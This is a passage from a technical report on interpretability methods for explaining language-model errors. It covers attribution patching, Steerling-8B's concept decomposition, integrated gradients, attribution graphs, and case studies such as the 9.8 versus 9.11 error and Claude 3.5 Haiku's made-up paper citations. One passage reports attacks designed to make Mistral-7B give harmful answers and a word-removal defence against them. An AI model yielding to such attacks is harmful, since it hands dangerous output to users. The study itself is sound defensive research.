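The estimate assumes that the slope stays about the same between the latent's activation on the prompt and its average activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that this fails on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Suppose a latent's effect is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*p*</sup>), where *p* is its activation, and that *p* is 8 on this prompt and 0 on average. Replacing the activation with its average changes the effect by about 0.50. But the slope at *p* = 8 is only about 0.0003, and the linear estimate is 8 times that, or less than 0.003. The estimate wrongly makes the latent look irrelevant because, when the latent is this active, a small change in its activation makes almost no difference.

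Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, addresses this by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points, starting at 0, it gives about 0.60 in this example. That is still too high, but it would put the latent near the top of the list instead of the bottom. Each point requires a separate calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another replacement for plain gradients, uses fixed rules to pass shares of the output back through the network.

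Researchers have checked the linear estimate most often in a related setting, where the replacement value comes from a second prompt instead of an average. There, the exact experiment is called activation patching and the estimate is called attribution patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the two for connections between parts of a model and finds that the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (*R*² = 0.27). The line of best fit has a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were roughly twice as large as the exact effects. For the most extreme connection, the effect rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line drawn from the start overshot it.

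Marks and colleagues had better results with SAE latents. In the language model Pythia-70M, the estimate was accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low. This is encouraging because OpenAI's latents come from a middle layer. But Pythia-70M is tiny, with 70 million parameters, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report comparing their estimates with exact mean ablation in their own model.

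An overestimate does little harm if the engineer then suppresses the latent and measures the result, but a cause that the estimate misses never gets that test. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons for such misses. The first is a plateau, like the one above, in the calculation of how much attention the model gives each earlier token. Redoing that calculation exactly, and using gradients only for the steps after it, fixes the problem. The second is cancellation, in which a component supports the output by one route and opposes it by another. The two gradients can then sum to almost zero, even though a larger change to the component would alter the output. Randomly dropping some of the routes during the backward pass exposes many of these cases. The paper also suggests patching random groups of the components that still look unimportant, to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed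 effect.

More recent papers propose ways to correct the estimate itself. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for the loss's curvature as well as its slope. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) combines the linear estimates with a small number of exact results. A single backward pass gives all the linear estimates, and each exact result takes one intervention on one component for one prompt, so a few of them add little computation. An engineer with one failure to explain can more simply run exact mean ablation on the top 100 latents. That takes 100 runs instead of two million and removes the false alarms, but it does not recover latents that the estimate missed.

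### The exact sum in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B needs no such approximation, because its concepts sit directly before the logits. Two small networks read the hidden state *h* at each position. One gives an activation between 0 and 1 to each of 33,732 known concepts, which are the ones Guide Labs named before training. The other does this for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model is free to use as it likes. The known part of the hidden state is the sum of the activations *k<sub>i</sub>* times the directions *K<sub>i</sub>*, the unknown part is the sum of *u<sub>j</sub>* times *U<sub>j</sub>*, and the residual *ε* is the rest of *h*. The logit of a token *y* is then:

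*ℓ<sub>y</sub>* = sum of *k<sub>i</sub>* (*K<sub>i</sub>* · *W<sub>y</sub>*) + sum of *u<sub>j</sub>* (*U<sub>j</sub>* · *W<sub>y</sub>*) + *ε* · *W<sub>y</sub>*

The program can compute each term directly, without gradients. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at any position, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual. To rank the concepts behind a passage, Guide Labs adds up each concept's terms over the passage's tokens.

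Four losses shape these parts during training. The first is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which uses the recombined hidden state. The second compares the known concepts with the labels. Since the labels cover whole passages, Guide Labs computes the probability that a concept occurs at least once in the passage:

*k*<sub>passage</sub> = 1 − product over tokens of (1 − *k*<sub>token</sub>)

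Two tokens with activations of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Any one strongly active token is enough to satisfy this loss. The third loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. The fourth penalises statistical dependence between the known and unknown parts, so the model does not store the same information twice.

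Guide Labs takes two further measures against shortcuts. Early in training, it feeds forward the labelled concept values instead of the model's own predictions, which keeps the model from putting extra information into the activations, and it later phases this out. It also randomly sets parts of the residual to zero, at a rate of 0.1 and later 0.3, to discourage the model from relying on the residual.

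The fourth loss matters for debugging because the sum stays exact even if the known and unknown parts overlap. If a named concept and an unnamed one both carry the information that a patient is elderly, the division of credit between them is largely arbitrary, and the patient's age may have affected the output even if the named concept receives a low attribution. Guide Labs reports that this overlap rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. A shorter second round of training with a revised penalty reduced the measured overlap by 19%.

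For a single prediction, the sum of concept terms gives the exact change in the logit from removing one concept's term and leaving the others fixed. It doesn't give the effect of removing the concept at an earlier layer, because that would change the hidden state that produces all the other activations. It also doesn't cover later predictions once the model has chosen a different word, because those predictions start from a different text.

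### How much the residual carries

The design that Guide Labs described in December 2025 computed the output from the known and unknown concepts alone, with no residual, so an error in reconstructing the hidden state *h* became an error in the logits. The released model adds a residual, defined as *h* minus the two concept parts. The three parts therefore always add up to *h*, even if the concepts are meaningless.

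Contributions can add up exactly to the logits even when the explanation is worthless. In the earlier example, the hidden state was (2, 1), the lists for Paris and London were (1, 3) and (3, −2), and their logits were 5 and 4. Suppose someone claims that a concept called "bananas" contributes (10, −7) to this hidden state, which leaves a residual of (−8, 8). For "Paris", "bananas" contributes −11 to the logit and the residual contributes 16, which add up to 5. For "London", they contribute 44 and −40, which add up to 4.

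The same is true of SAEs. Marks and colleagues write a hidden state as the sum of its latents, a constant and an error term. This sum is exact for any SAE because the error term is again whatever is left over. Guide Labs warns of "residual domination", in which the decomposition is algebraically exact but uninformative in practice. Steerling-8B's sum is therefore informative only to the extent that training gave the concepts their intended meanings and kept the residual small.

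To measure the second of these, Guide Labs adds up the absolute contributions of the known part, the unknown part and the residual to a logit, then computes the share that comes from the known and unknown parts. Averaged over held-out text, this share was 0.851 after pretraining and 0.876 after the second round. Guide Labs' documentation for the model's software package describes the residual as a small correction term. After the second round, the residual still made up about an eighth of the total, which is small for most purposes but may matter when explaining a particular error.

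The 0.876 includes the unknown concepts, so it is not the share from concepts that had names before training. Using absolute values can also hide contributions that cancel each other. If the known part contributes +40, the unknown part −38 and the residual +3, the concepts' share is 0.96, but the logit is 5 and would be only 2 without the residual. Even "bananas" would have a share of 0.41 for "Paris" and 0.52 for "London".

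The figure also describes single logits, whereas an error depends on the difference between two. Suppose the concepts add 20 to both the wrong and the right answer, and the residual adds 2 to the wrong answer and 1 to the right one. The concepts' share is 0.91 for the wrong answer and 0.95 for the right one, both above the reported average. Yet the wrong answer leads by 1, and the whole lead comes from the residual. With Steerling-8B, an engineer can easily compute the residual's part of the lead for a particular failure, which the average over ordinary text does not show.

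Another way to assess the residual is to remove it. In the release announcement, Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the residual mattered more in an experiment in the technical report, where Guide Labs trained two versions of a model with about one billion parameters, one with the residual and one without. The version without it had a clearly higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, it scored about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the other version. Chance is 0.25, so its improvement over guessing was little more than half as large.

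These results are compatible because the finished 8-billion-parameter model had learned to work with gaps in its residual, while the smaller model was trained without one. The residual might be useful mainly during training, or it might carry details that multiple-choice benchmarks do not test. Guide Labs kept it because of the second experiment.

The version without a residual had a concept share of exactly 1.0. Guide Labs rightly does not take this as a sign of better concepts, because without a residual the concepts had to account for the whole hidden state. In a separate experiment, a more compact way of storing the unknown concepts' directions lowered the share from about 0.90 to 0.80 without changing the model's ability or the meaning of its known concepts. The share evidently depends on engineering choices as well as on how much of the model's behaviour people can understand.

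SAE errors can matter much more than their size suggests. Marks and colleagues found that they made up between 1% and 15% of the variance of the hidden states and other activations, but removing them from the running hidden state severely disrupted Pythia-70M. Removing them from inside the attention and neuron layers did less damage. Marks and colleagues therefore also compute attributions for the error terms and show these terms next to the latents. OpenAI's ranking contains only latents, so it would still list a top 100 even if a failure came mainly from the SAE's error term.

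### Gradient, attribution and steering as evidence

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. The gradient identifies latents that could make a completion more likely, which helps in choosing a latent to steer with, while attribution identifies those that were also active on the prompt. In the chest-pain example, "sarcasm" has the steepest negative gradient in the table, and adding it would readily produce the dismissive answer. But it was no more active than usual, so it did not contribute to this answer.

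Steering tests an actual change instead of an estimated one, but like the gradient, it can show that a latent affects the output without showing that it caused the failure. If researchers add a latent to a well-behaved model and the bad behaviour appears, they have shown that the latent can cause that behaviour, but not that it did so in the faulty model. Subtracting a latent from the faulty model can also mislead, because the result depends on how much they subtract. For example, subtracting 2 from "sarcasm" would raise the loss of the bad answer by about 1.6, even though that latent was only at its average. Subtracting 2 from "false reassurance" would raise the loss by only 1.0, so "sarcasm" would appear to be the stronger cause although it was not responsible. Returning each latent to its average avoids this mistake, because "sarcasm" is already at its average and would not change.

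Strong steering can also stop a bad answer by making the text worse in general. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, steered Steerling-8B toward each of 100 concepts on 20 prompts and had another model score the results from 0 to 2. The score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, but the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Comparisons with random latents are therefore useful, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing include the typical range of random latents' effects. If a suspected latent reduces the bad behaviour no more than a random one does, the reduction may come from the steering itself.

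Failure to steer with a concept is also weak evidence that the concept did not cause the output. When Guide Labs tested Steerling-8B after pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts, among the less frequent ones, never became active at any steering strength. Training had not included such injections, so the model had not learned to respond to them, regardless of how those concepts affected its ordinary output. Guide Labs then trained it to respond, and the steering scores improved.

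A concept can be suppressed in different ways. Subtracting the direction of a concept about academic and commercial publishing from the output raised the logits of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because those words pointed in the opposite direction. Guide Labs therefore lowers only the words whose logits the concept raises, and also pushes the hidden state away from the concept at earlier layers. This may work better for keeping a subject out of the text, but its success does not confirm the displayed attribution, which concerns a single term in a sum. Nguyen describes a simpler intervention that removes a concept's contribution at the bottleneck, for instance to stop the model from discussing tenancy law when a user complains about a landlord. The simpler intervention is better for checking an attribution because it removes the term that the display lists.

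## Which parts of the input activated the concept

Suppose an engineer has confirmed that the concept "dates and verses" caused the wrong answer about 9.8 and 9.11. The engineer now needs to find what in the prompt activated it. Rewording the prompt can work for a short question, but a long prompt has too many parts to test by hand. Input attribution narrows them down by estimating how much each token contributed to the concept's activation.

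### Integrated gradients from tokens to a concept

For this step, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, the method that averages a slope at several points between two values. The program starts from a baseline, an input that stands for "no information". It moves each token's embedding, the learned list of numbers for that token, from the baseline to its real value in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the concept's activation. The attribution of token *t* is:

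(*T<sub>t</sub>* − *T*<sub>base</sub>) · (average of *g<sub>t</sub>* over the steps)

Here *T<sub>t</sub>* is the token's embedding, *T*<sub>base</sub> is the baseline embedding, and *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gradient at that token's position. The same formula gives the attribution from a token to the output if a logit replaces the activation.

In an invented example, each token's embedding is a single number. The decimal point in "9.11" has the value 1, the token "11" has the value 0.8, and both are 0 at the baseline. The activation of "dates and verses" is the product of the two values, so it needs both tokens and reaches 0.8. The slope of the activation with respect to the point's value is calculated at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of the way from the baseline to the input. The four slopes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the point's change from 0 to 1 gives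 an attribution of 0.4, and the same calculation for "11" also gives 0.4.

The two attributions of 0.4 add up to the activation of 0.8. A single gradient at the real prompt would have given 0.8 to each token, which adds up to twice the activation. In this example, removing either token would bring the activation to zero, rather than lower it by 0.4, because the activation needs both. Integrated gradients divides the credit for this joint effect between the tokens, so a token's attribution can differ from how much the activation would fall without it.

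The result also doesn't show whether the tokens should have activated the concept. "9.11" might have high attribution both in a question about decimals and in one about a Bible verse, but the activation would be a mistake only in the first. The engineer has to read the highlighted tokens in context and decide whether they express the concept.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients attributes only the difference between the concept's activation on the real prompt and on the baseline. If the engineer chose a row of full stops as the baseline, the decimal point in "9.11" would match the baseline and get no attribution. "11" would get the whole 0.8, so the engineer might suspect the number eleven instead of the number format.

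Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of teaching material on attribution, lists several possible baselines for language models, including zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text. It warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. A model that never received zeros in training could respond to them in any way, even though they may look neutral to a person. If zeros gave "dates and verses" an activation of 0.6, the scores for the tokens of the real prompt would add up to only 0.2.

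Guide Labs uses the mask token, which marks a position the model has yet to fill in, as its baseline. It argues that this choice is natural and represents "no meaningful information" because Steerling-8B saw the token throughout training. This is a good reason to prefer it to zeros, though Guide Labs' post doesn't compare the two in an experiment. Masking a word differs from deleting it, because the model was trained to guess what belongs in a masked position. If an engineer checks an attribution by masking one word, the model may infer that word from the rest of the sentence, and the concept may stay active.

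Even with a well-chosen baseline, the path from it to the input causes a separate problem. An embedding halfway between the mask and "11" belongs to no token, so the model has not seen it in training either. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients can be unreliable when its path crosses regions with noisy gradients.

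The engineer also has to decide which text counts as input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, points out that a word the model has already written is both an output and an input to later predictions. If the model begins its answer with "In chapter 9", those words may activate "dates and verses" in the next sentence. An attribution limited to the user's prompt would miss this effect. Including the model's own words would correctly show it, but the engineer would still need to find out why the model wrote them.

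### Intermediate concepts in attribution graphs

Integrated gradients traces a concept's activation back to the input tokens without showing any concepts in between. If the prompt activated a concept for "two numbers with a point between them", which then activated "dates and verses", integrated gradients would show only the tokens. An attribution graph also shows intermediate concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a graph for one prompt and one output.

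Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's neurons, which are hard to interpret one by one, with the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is similar to an SAE but is trained to predict the neurons' output rather than rebuild the hidden state. Each latent reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' predicted output at that layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

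For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. Even so, an engineer could hardly explain a particular failure with a replacement model that often gives a different answer.

Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from the others, and the factors that rescale the hidden states. The adjusted model then reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but the original may compute that output in a different way.

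With these values frozen, the input to each latent is a plain sum. The graph has a node for each token, active latent, error term and candidate output. The edge from a latent *s* to a later latent *t* has the value:

*A<sub>s→t</sub>* = *a<sub>s</sub>* × *w<sub>s→t</sub>*

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of *s* and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the weight from *s* to *t* on this prompt. If "two numbers with a point between them" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 on "dates and verses", its edge is 0.6. The edges into a latent add up to its input, and the latent activates only if that input passes a threshold.

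Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then group similar latents by hand.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to latents for writing that word's first letter, which support the output "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph can't show because it treats attention patterns as fixed. A spurious input feature that works by drawing attention to the wrong passage could look equally unimportant.

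Error terms are another gap. They have no incoming edges, so if much of a concept's input comes from an error term, the engineer can't trace that part back to the prompt. To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a latent's activation in the original model and check whether other latents and the output respond as predicted. The results were generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. An engineer debugging a failure would want to run this test on the suspected path.

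### Wrong and right tokens on ordinary benchmarks

Demonstrations on chosen prompts don't show how often attribution helps with the errors models make in normal use. For *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Share kept for analysis | Average input in tokens |
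|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step agent tasks | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

For each failure, Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four language models proposed this token, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a better replacement token and kept the failure only if the substitution led to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 above the better token's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. About a fifth of the failures passed. On IFEval and GAIA2, they excluded roughly two-thirds because they found no suitable replacement, so the results describe errors that changing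 one token could fix.

Tan and colleagues again explain the wrong answer's lead, but they divide it among input tokens instead of concepts. They use AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, which needs only one modified backward pass. Tokens with positive attributions support the wrong answer, and those with negative attributions support the right one. In a sample of 12 failures, using other plausible replacement tokens made a modest difference, leaving an average of 7.5 of the ten most positive tokens the same.

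The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the models gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one prompt, a user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and adds a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but it got a negative attribution only in the larger Qwen3-4B, not in Qwen3-0.6B.

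In other failures, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. For example, one coding task asks for the even digits between *a* and *b*. Its examples show that *b* can be the smaller number, so the loop should start with "range(min", but Qwen3-0.6B writes "range(a". The token "(a" in the task description had a high attribution for this error, and a much lower one in Qwen3-8B. Tan and colleagues call the token irrelevant, but correct code also uses the variable *a*, so the model may have erred by copying the order of the arguments.

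Tan and colleagues attribute 70% of 20 IFEval failures to an underweighted relevant token alone, 5% to an overweighted irrelevant token alone, and 25% to both together. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the shares among 19 failures were 58%, 10.5% and 31.5%, respectively. Overweighted tokens were more prominent on EvalPlus and GAIA2, usually together with underweighted ones.

Input attribution explained little in 23 of 57 failures (40%) from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus. (Tan and colleagues describe these 57 as all the usable failures from the three benchmarks, but the shares in the table imply about 145.) Input attribution was enough to explain most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even after a second analysis with attribution graphs. These graphs connect whole hidden states at each position and layer, so they don't identify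 any concepts. In one MATH failure, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4", then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. No word in the problem explains the wrong digit, and finding the cause would probably require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

The graph does sometimes help. One IFEval prompt asks the model to repeat a request and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, Qwen3-0.6B should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", the word that begins the next sentence of the prompt. Both the brackets and "First" had large input attributions, so the attributions alone did not explain why "First" beat the brackets by 5.25. In the graph, support for the brackets overtook support for "First" at layer 16, but support for "First" grew more in later layers.

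Tan and colleagues also masked the tokens with the highest attributions in 60 randomly chosen failures. In every case, the model stopped preferring the wrong token, after an average of 1.7 tokens were masked. When they used plain gradients to choose the tokens, masking took an average of 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. This is good evidence that the masked tokens affected the error, though the model's new choice may also have been wrong. It is weaker evidence for underweighting, because masking other words doesn't show that the model neglected "commas".

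The categories also depend on what people think the model should have used. Before two annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 83% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

If an overweighted token really is irrelevant, it is a spurious input feature. Underweighting is harder to classify because it has two possible explanations. The word "commas" may not have activated a concept for the restriction, or it may have activated the concept, but with too little effect on the output. Tan and colleagues measure the whole path from token to output, so their result is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, an engineer would need the attribution from "commas" to the concept.

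In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven popular input-attribution methods on relevant passages surrounded by irrelevant text. All of them gave noticeable weight to the irrelevant text, and the error grew with input length. If a token in a 12,000-token GAIA2 prompt appears overweighted, the fault might therefore be in the attribution method rather than the model.

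### Retrieved passages that resemble the question

Many systems search a document collection and add the retrieved passages to the prompt before the model answers. The model may use a passage because it shares words with the question, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in attribution graphs from Llama-3 8B Instruct. They compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones on each of three question-answering benchmarks. The graphs for incorrect answers had shorter paths and fewer connections, and their influence was concentrated in fewer places.

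Guo and colleagues then built a set of 667 questions with both helpful and distracting passages. In the graphs for wrong answers, the question tokens influenced one another less in the early layers, and more of their influence went to parts of the answer taken from the passages. They conclude that the model used evidence that matched the question only on the surface. Such evidence would be a spurious input feature that spans a whole passage, but harder questions could also both weaken the influence among question tokens and cause more errors.

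An intervention gives the explanation some causal support. In the early layers, Guo and colleagues increased attention among the question's tokens and reduced attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. The intervention also tests the effect of changing the model's attention, which the graphs treat as fixed. However, the gain is small, and because the three changes were made together, the result doesn't show which one helped or whether the distracting passages had caused the corrected errors.

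### Words in the prompt as "concepts"

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, a method in which "concepts" are meaningful words in the prompt, mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In this report's terms, these words are input features rather than concepts.

ConceptX keeps a random selection of these words and replaces the others with neutral alternatives that fit the sentence. (Other versions delete the words or use antonyms.) The model answers the altered prompt, and a second model measures how similar the answer is to a target, such as the original answer or a word like "woman". After many selections, the importance of a word *c* is:

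average similarity with *c* kept − average similarity with *c* replaced

If the average is 0.7 with the word "woman" in the prompt and 0.5 without it, the word's importance is 0.2.

Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and were meant to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases for each of three models. TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. ConceptX had an advantage because it ignores words such as "you" and "are", so it ranks fewer words. A high rank for the gender word also doesn't show that the answer was stereotyped, because when the target is the word "woman", an answer that merely addresses the user as a woman will score higher than one that does not.

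ConceptX needs only the model's answers, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-4o mini. Because it changes the prompt, it can show that a word affects the output, but not which internal concept the word acted through, so it can't separate a misfire from a harmful association. Token-to-concept attribution can help distinguish these cases, but it requires access to the model's internals and doesn't by itself show the effect on the answer.

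In another experiment, Amara and colleagues removed the most important word from prompts designed to make Mistral-7B give harmful answers. The attacks' success rate fell from 46.3% to 24.2%, while removing a random word lowered it to 38.3%. Removing the most important word is useful as a defence, but deleting a word such as "drug" changes what the user is asking, so the model may have answered a less harmful question. The experiment therefore doesn't serve as the rewording test.

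ConceptX also does not score short words such as "not" and "without", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. Amara and colleagues found that removing TokenSHAP's top-ranked word from film reviews changed Gemma-3-4B's predicted sentiment more than removing ConceptX's did. They attribute this to the model's reliance on those unscored words. An engineer who used ConceptX on the itinerary prompt could learn how much "commas" mattered, but not whether the model had overlooked the "not" before "allowed".

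## Failures that began with the surface form of the input

### 9.8 and 9.11 in Llama

In October 2024, Transluce demonstrated Monitor by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered 9.11. Monitor showed active groups of neurons whose descriptions concerned dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.8 when the numbers are read as either.

Transluce then removed the verse neurons' activations and reported that accuracy on number comparisons rose by 21 percentage points. How much of the fault this explains depends on Llama's starting accuracy. A rise of 21 points would remove every error if Llama had started at 79%, but less than half of them if it had started at 55%, which is close to guessing. In the second case, most of the errors would have had another cause.

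This suppression test is evidence that the verse neurons affect the comparison, but it doesn't show that the number format wrongly activated a concept of Bible verses. The neurons' descriptions may also be inaccurate. Choi and colleagues produced them so that users could search for neurons and steer them in ordinary language. They rate the descriptions as similar in quality to a human expert's on automated metrics. But a neuron that responds to any two numbers joined by a punctuation mark might activate most extremely on passages full of references like "John 3:16", and the explainer model would then describe it as a Bible neuron. In that case, its activation on "9.11" would be correct, and the fault would lie in its effect on the answer.

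A commenter on *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders* used Monitor the same way on a spelling question. Llama had answered "How many rs are in berry?" with zero. Monitor showed clusters for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is an anecdote about a single prompt. Asking how often the letter r occurs in "berry" would test the rupee explanation directly, because it avoids the plural "rs".

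*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the decimal error without any concept of verses. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens as whole numbers, and 11 is larger than 9. This explanation is hard to tell apart from Transluce's, because verse numbers are also whole numbers, so verse 11 comes after verse 9. The tokens might even activate the verse neurons.

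An engineer could try to separate the two explanations by asking Llama whether 9.8 kg or 9.11 kg is heavier. The digits stay the same, but the units don't fit Bible verses. If the verse neurons became inactive and Llama still answered 9.11, those neurons could not be causing that answer.

Receiving numbers as tokens doesn't by itself prevent a model from representing their size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the larger number only 55% of the time, but a simple linear classifier trained on its hidden states identified it 95% of the time. The hidden states therefore contained information that did not reach the answer. This is consistent with another concept outweighing the correct comparison, though Yuchi and colleagues caution that such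 a classifier shows what a model represents, not what it uses. They also found that models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, so Llama has no general difficulty comparing numbers.

Two of the other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named the second number in the question, whatever the values were. The order of the numbers was a spurious input feature for them. The wrong answer comes second in the usual question about 9.8 and 9.11, so anyone who repeats it should try both orders.

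The most direct follow-up is Sandoval's 2025 preprint *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, which studies the same question in the same Llama model. Sandoval kept the numbers and changed the format around them. Llama chose 9.11 every time in a question-and-answer format and in 95% of runs in the chat format, but never in a plain format that ended with "Answer:". This is in effect a rewording test, and it suggests that the digits "9.11" alone are not enough to cause the error. If the verse neurons are responsible, they should be less active in the plain format, or something should outweigh them there. Sandoval does not report their activations.

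Sandoval selected eight neurons whose activations seemed to rise most from the working format to the failing one. Steering these neurons toward their values in the working format never corrected the answer. This doesn't refute Transluce's explanation, because Sandoval chose the neurons by their activations, not their descriptions. Most of them also turned out to have nearly the same activations in both formats, so steering barely changed them.

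Sandoval corrected the error with a different intervention, copying the output of the attention heads (components that work side by side in an attention layer) in layer 10 from the plain format into the question-and-answer format. Llama then answered correctly every time. Copying in the other direction produced the error. These results locate a difference between the formats but don't identify a concept. Sandoval also lists 20 SAE latents involved in the comparison, with labels such as "magnitude comparator" and "question prefix". None of the labels refers to dates or verses, but one researcher selected the list, so such latents could still be involved.

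Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers in the question-and-answer format:

| Pair | Larger number | Choice if the digits after the point count as a whole number | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Wrong |

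If Llama compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should have failed on all five pairs, but it failed on only two. The verse explanation has the same problem, since verse 12 comes after verse 7. Both wrong answers end in ".11", which might point to dates or to something particular about that token, but five pairs are too few to tell. The change to layer 10 corrected the answer for the first pair but not the last.

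Sandoval's figures need independent confirmation. The main text describes the "Q: ... A:" prompt as always failing, but the appendix describes the same prompt as always working. For other models, the preprint reports error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. Sandoval also claims to have tested every combination of up to 16 even-numbered heads 50 times. For sets of eight heads alone, that would take 643,500 runs, but the preprint gives its total as more than 3,000.

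None of these three later papers repeats the suppression of the verse neurons. The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could measure those neurons in the formats that fail and the format that works, then suppress them in each.

### A familiar name in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's explanation of made-up answers comes from experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence.

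Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out why Claude declined in one case and guessed in the other. They started with the simpler questions of which sport Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan play. Claude declined by default because of a group of "can't answer" latents. Latents that respond to almost any prompt in the chat format helped activate this group, as did latents for unfamiliar names in Batkin's case.

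The default seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

For Jordan, both "known entity" and "known answer" latents inhibited this default. Several of the same latents were active on the Karpathy question, but more weakly.

Weak activation of the known-entity and known-answer latents can be enough to turn off Claude's default of declining to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat format gives "can't answer" 2 units of support and an unfamiliar name adds 1. For Batkin the total is 3, and Claude declines. If the latents subtract 6 for Jordan and 2.5 for Karpathy, the totals are −4 and −0.5. The default is off in both cases, even though Claude has much less information about Karpathy.

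Lindsey and colleagues then changed the latents' activations in the original model:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | Claude names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" | Claude sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise "unknown name" | Claude still does not decline |
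| A paper by Batson | Raise "known answer" | Claude makes up an answer, and the effect grows with the strength of the change |
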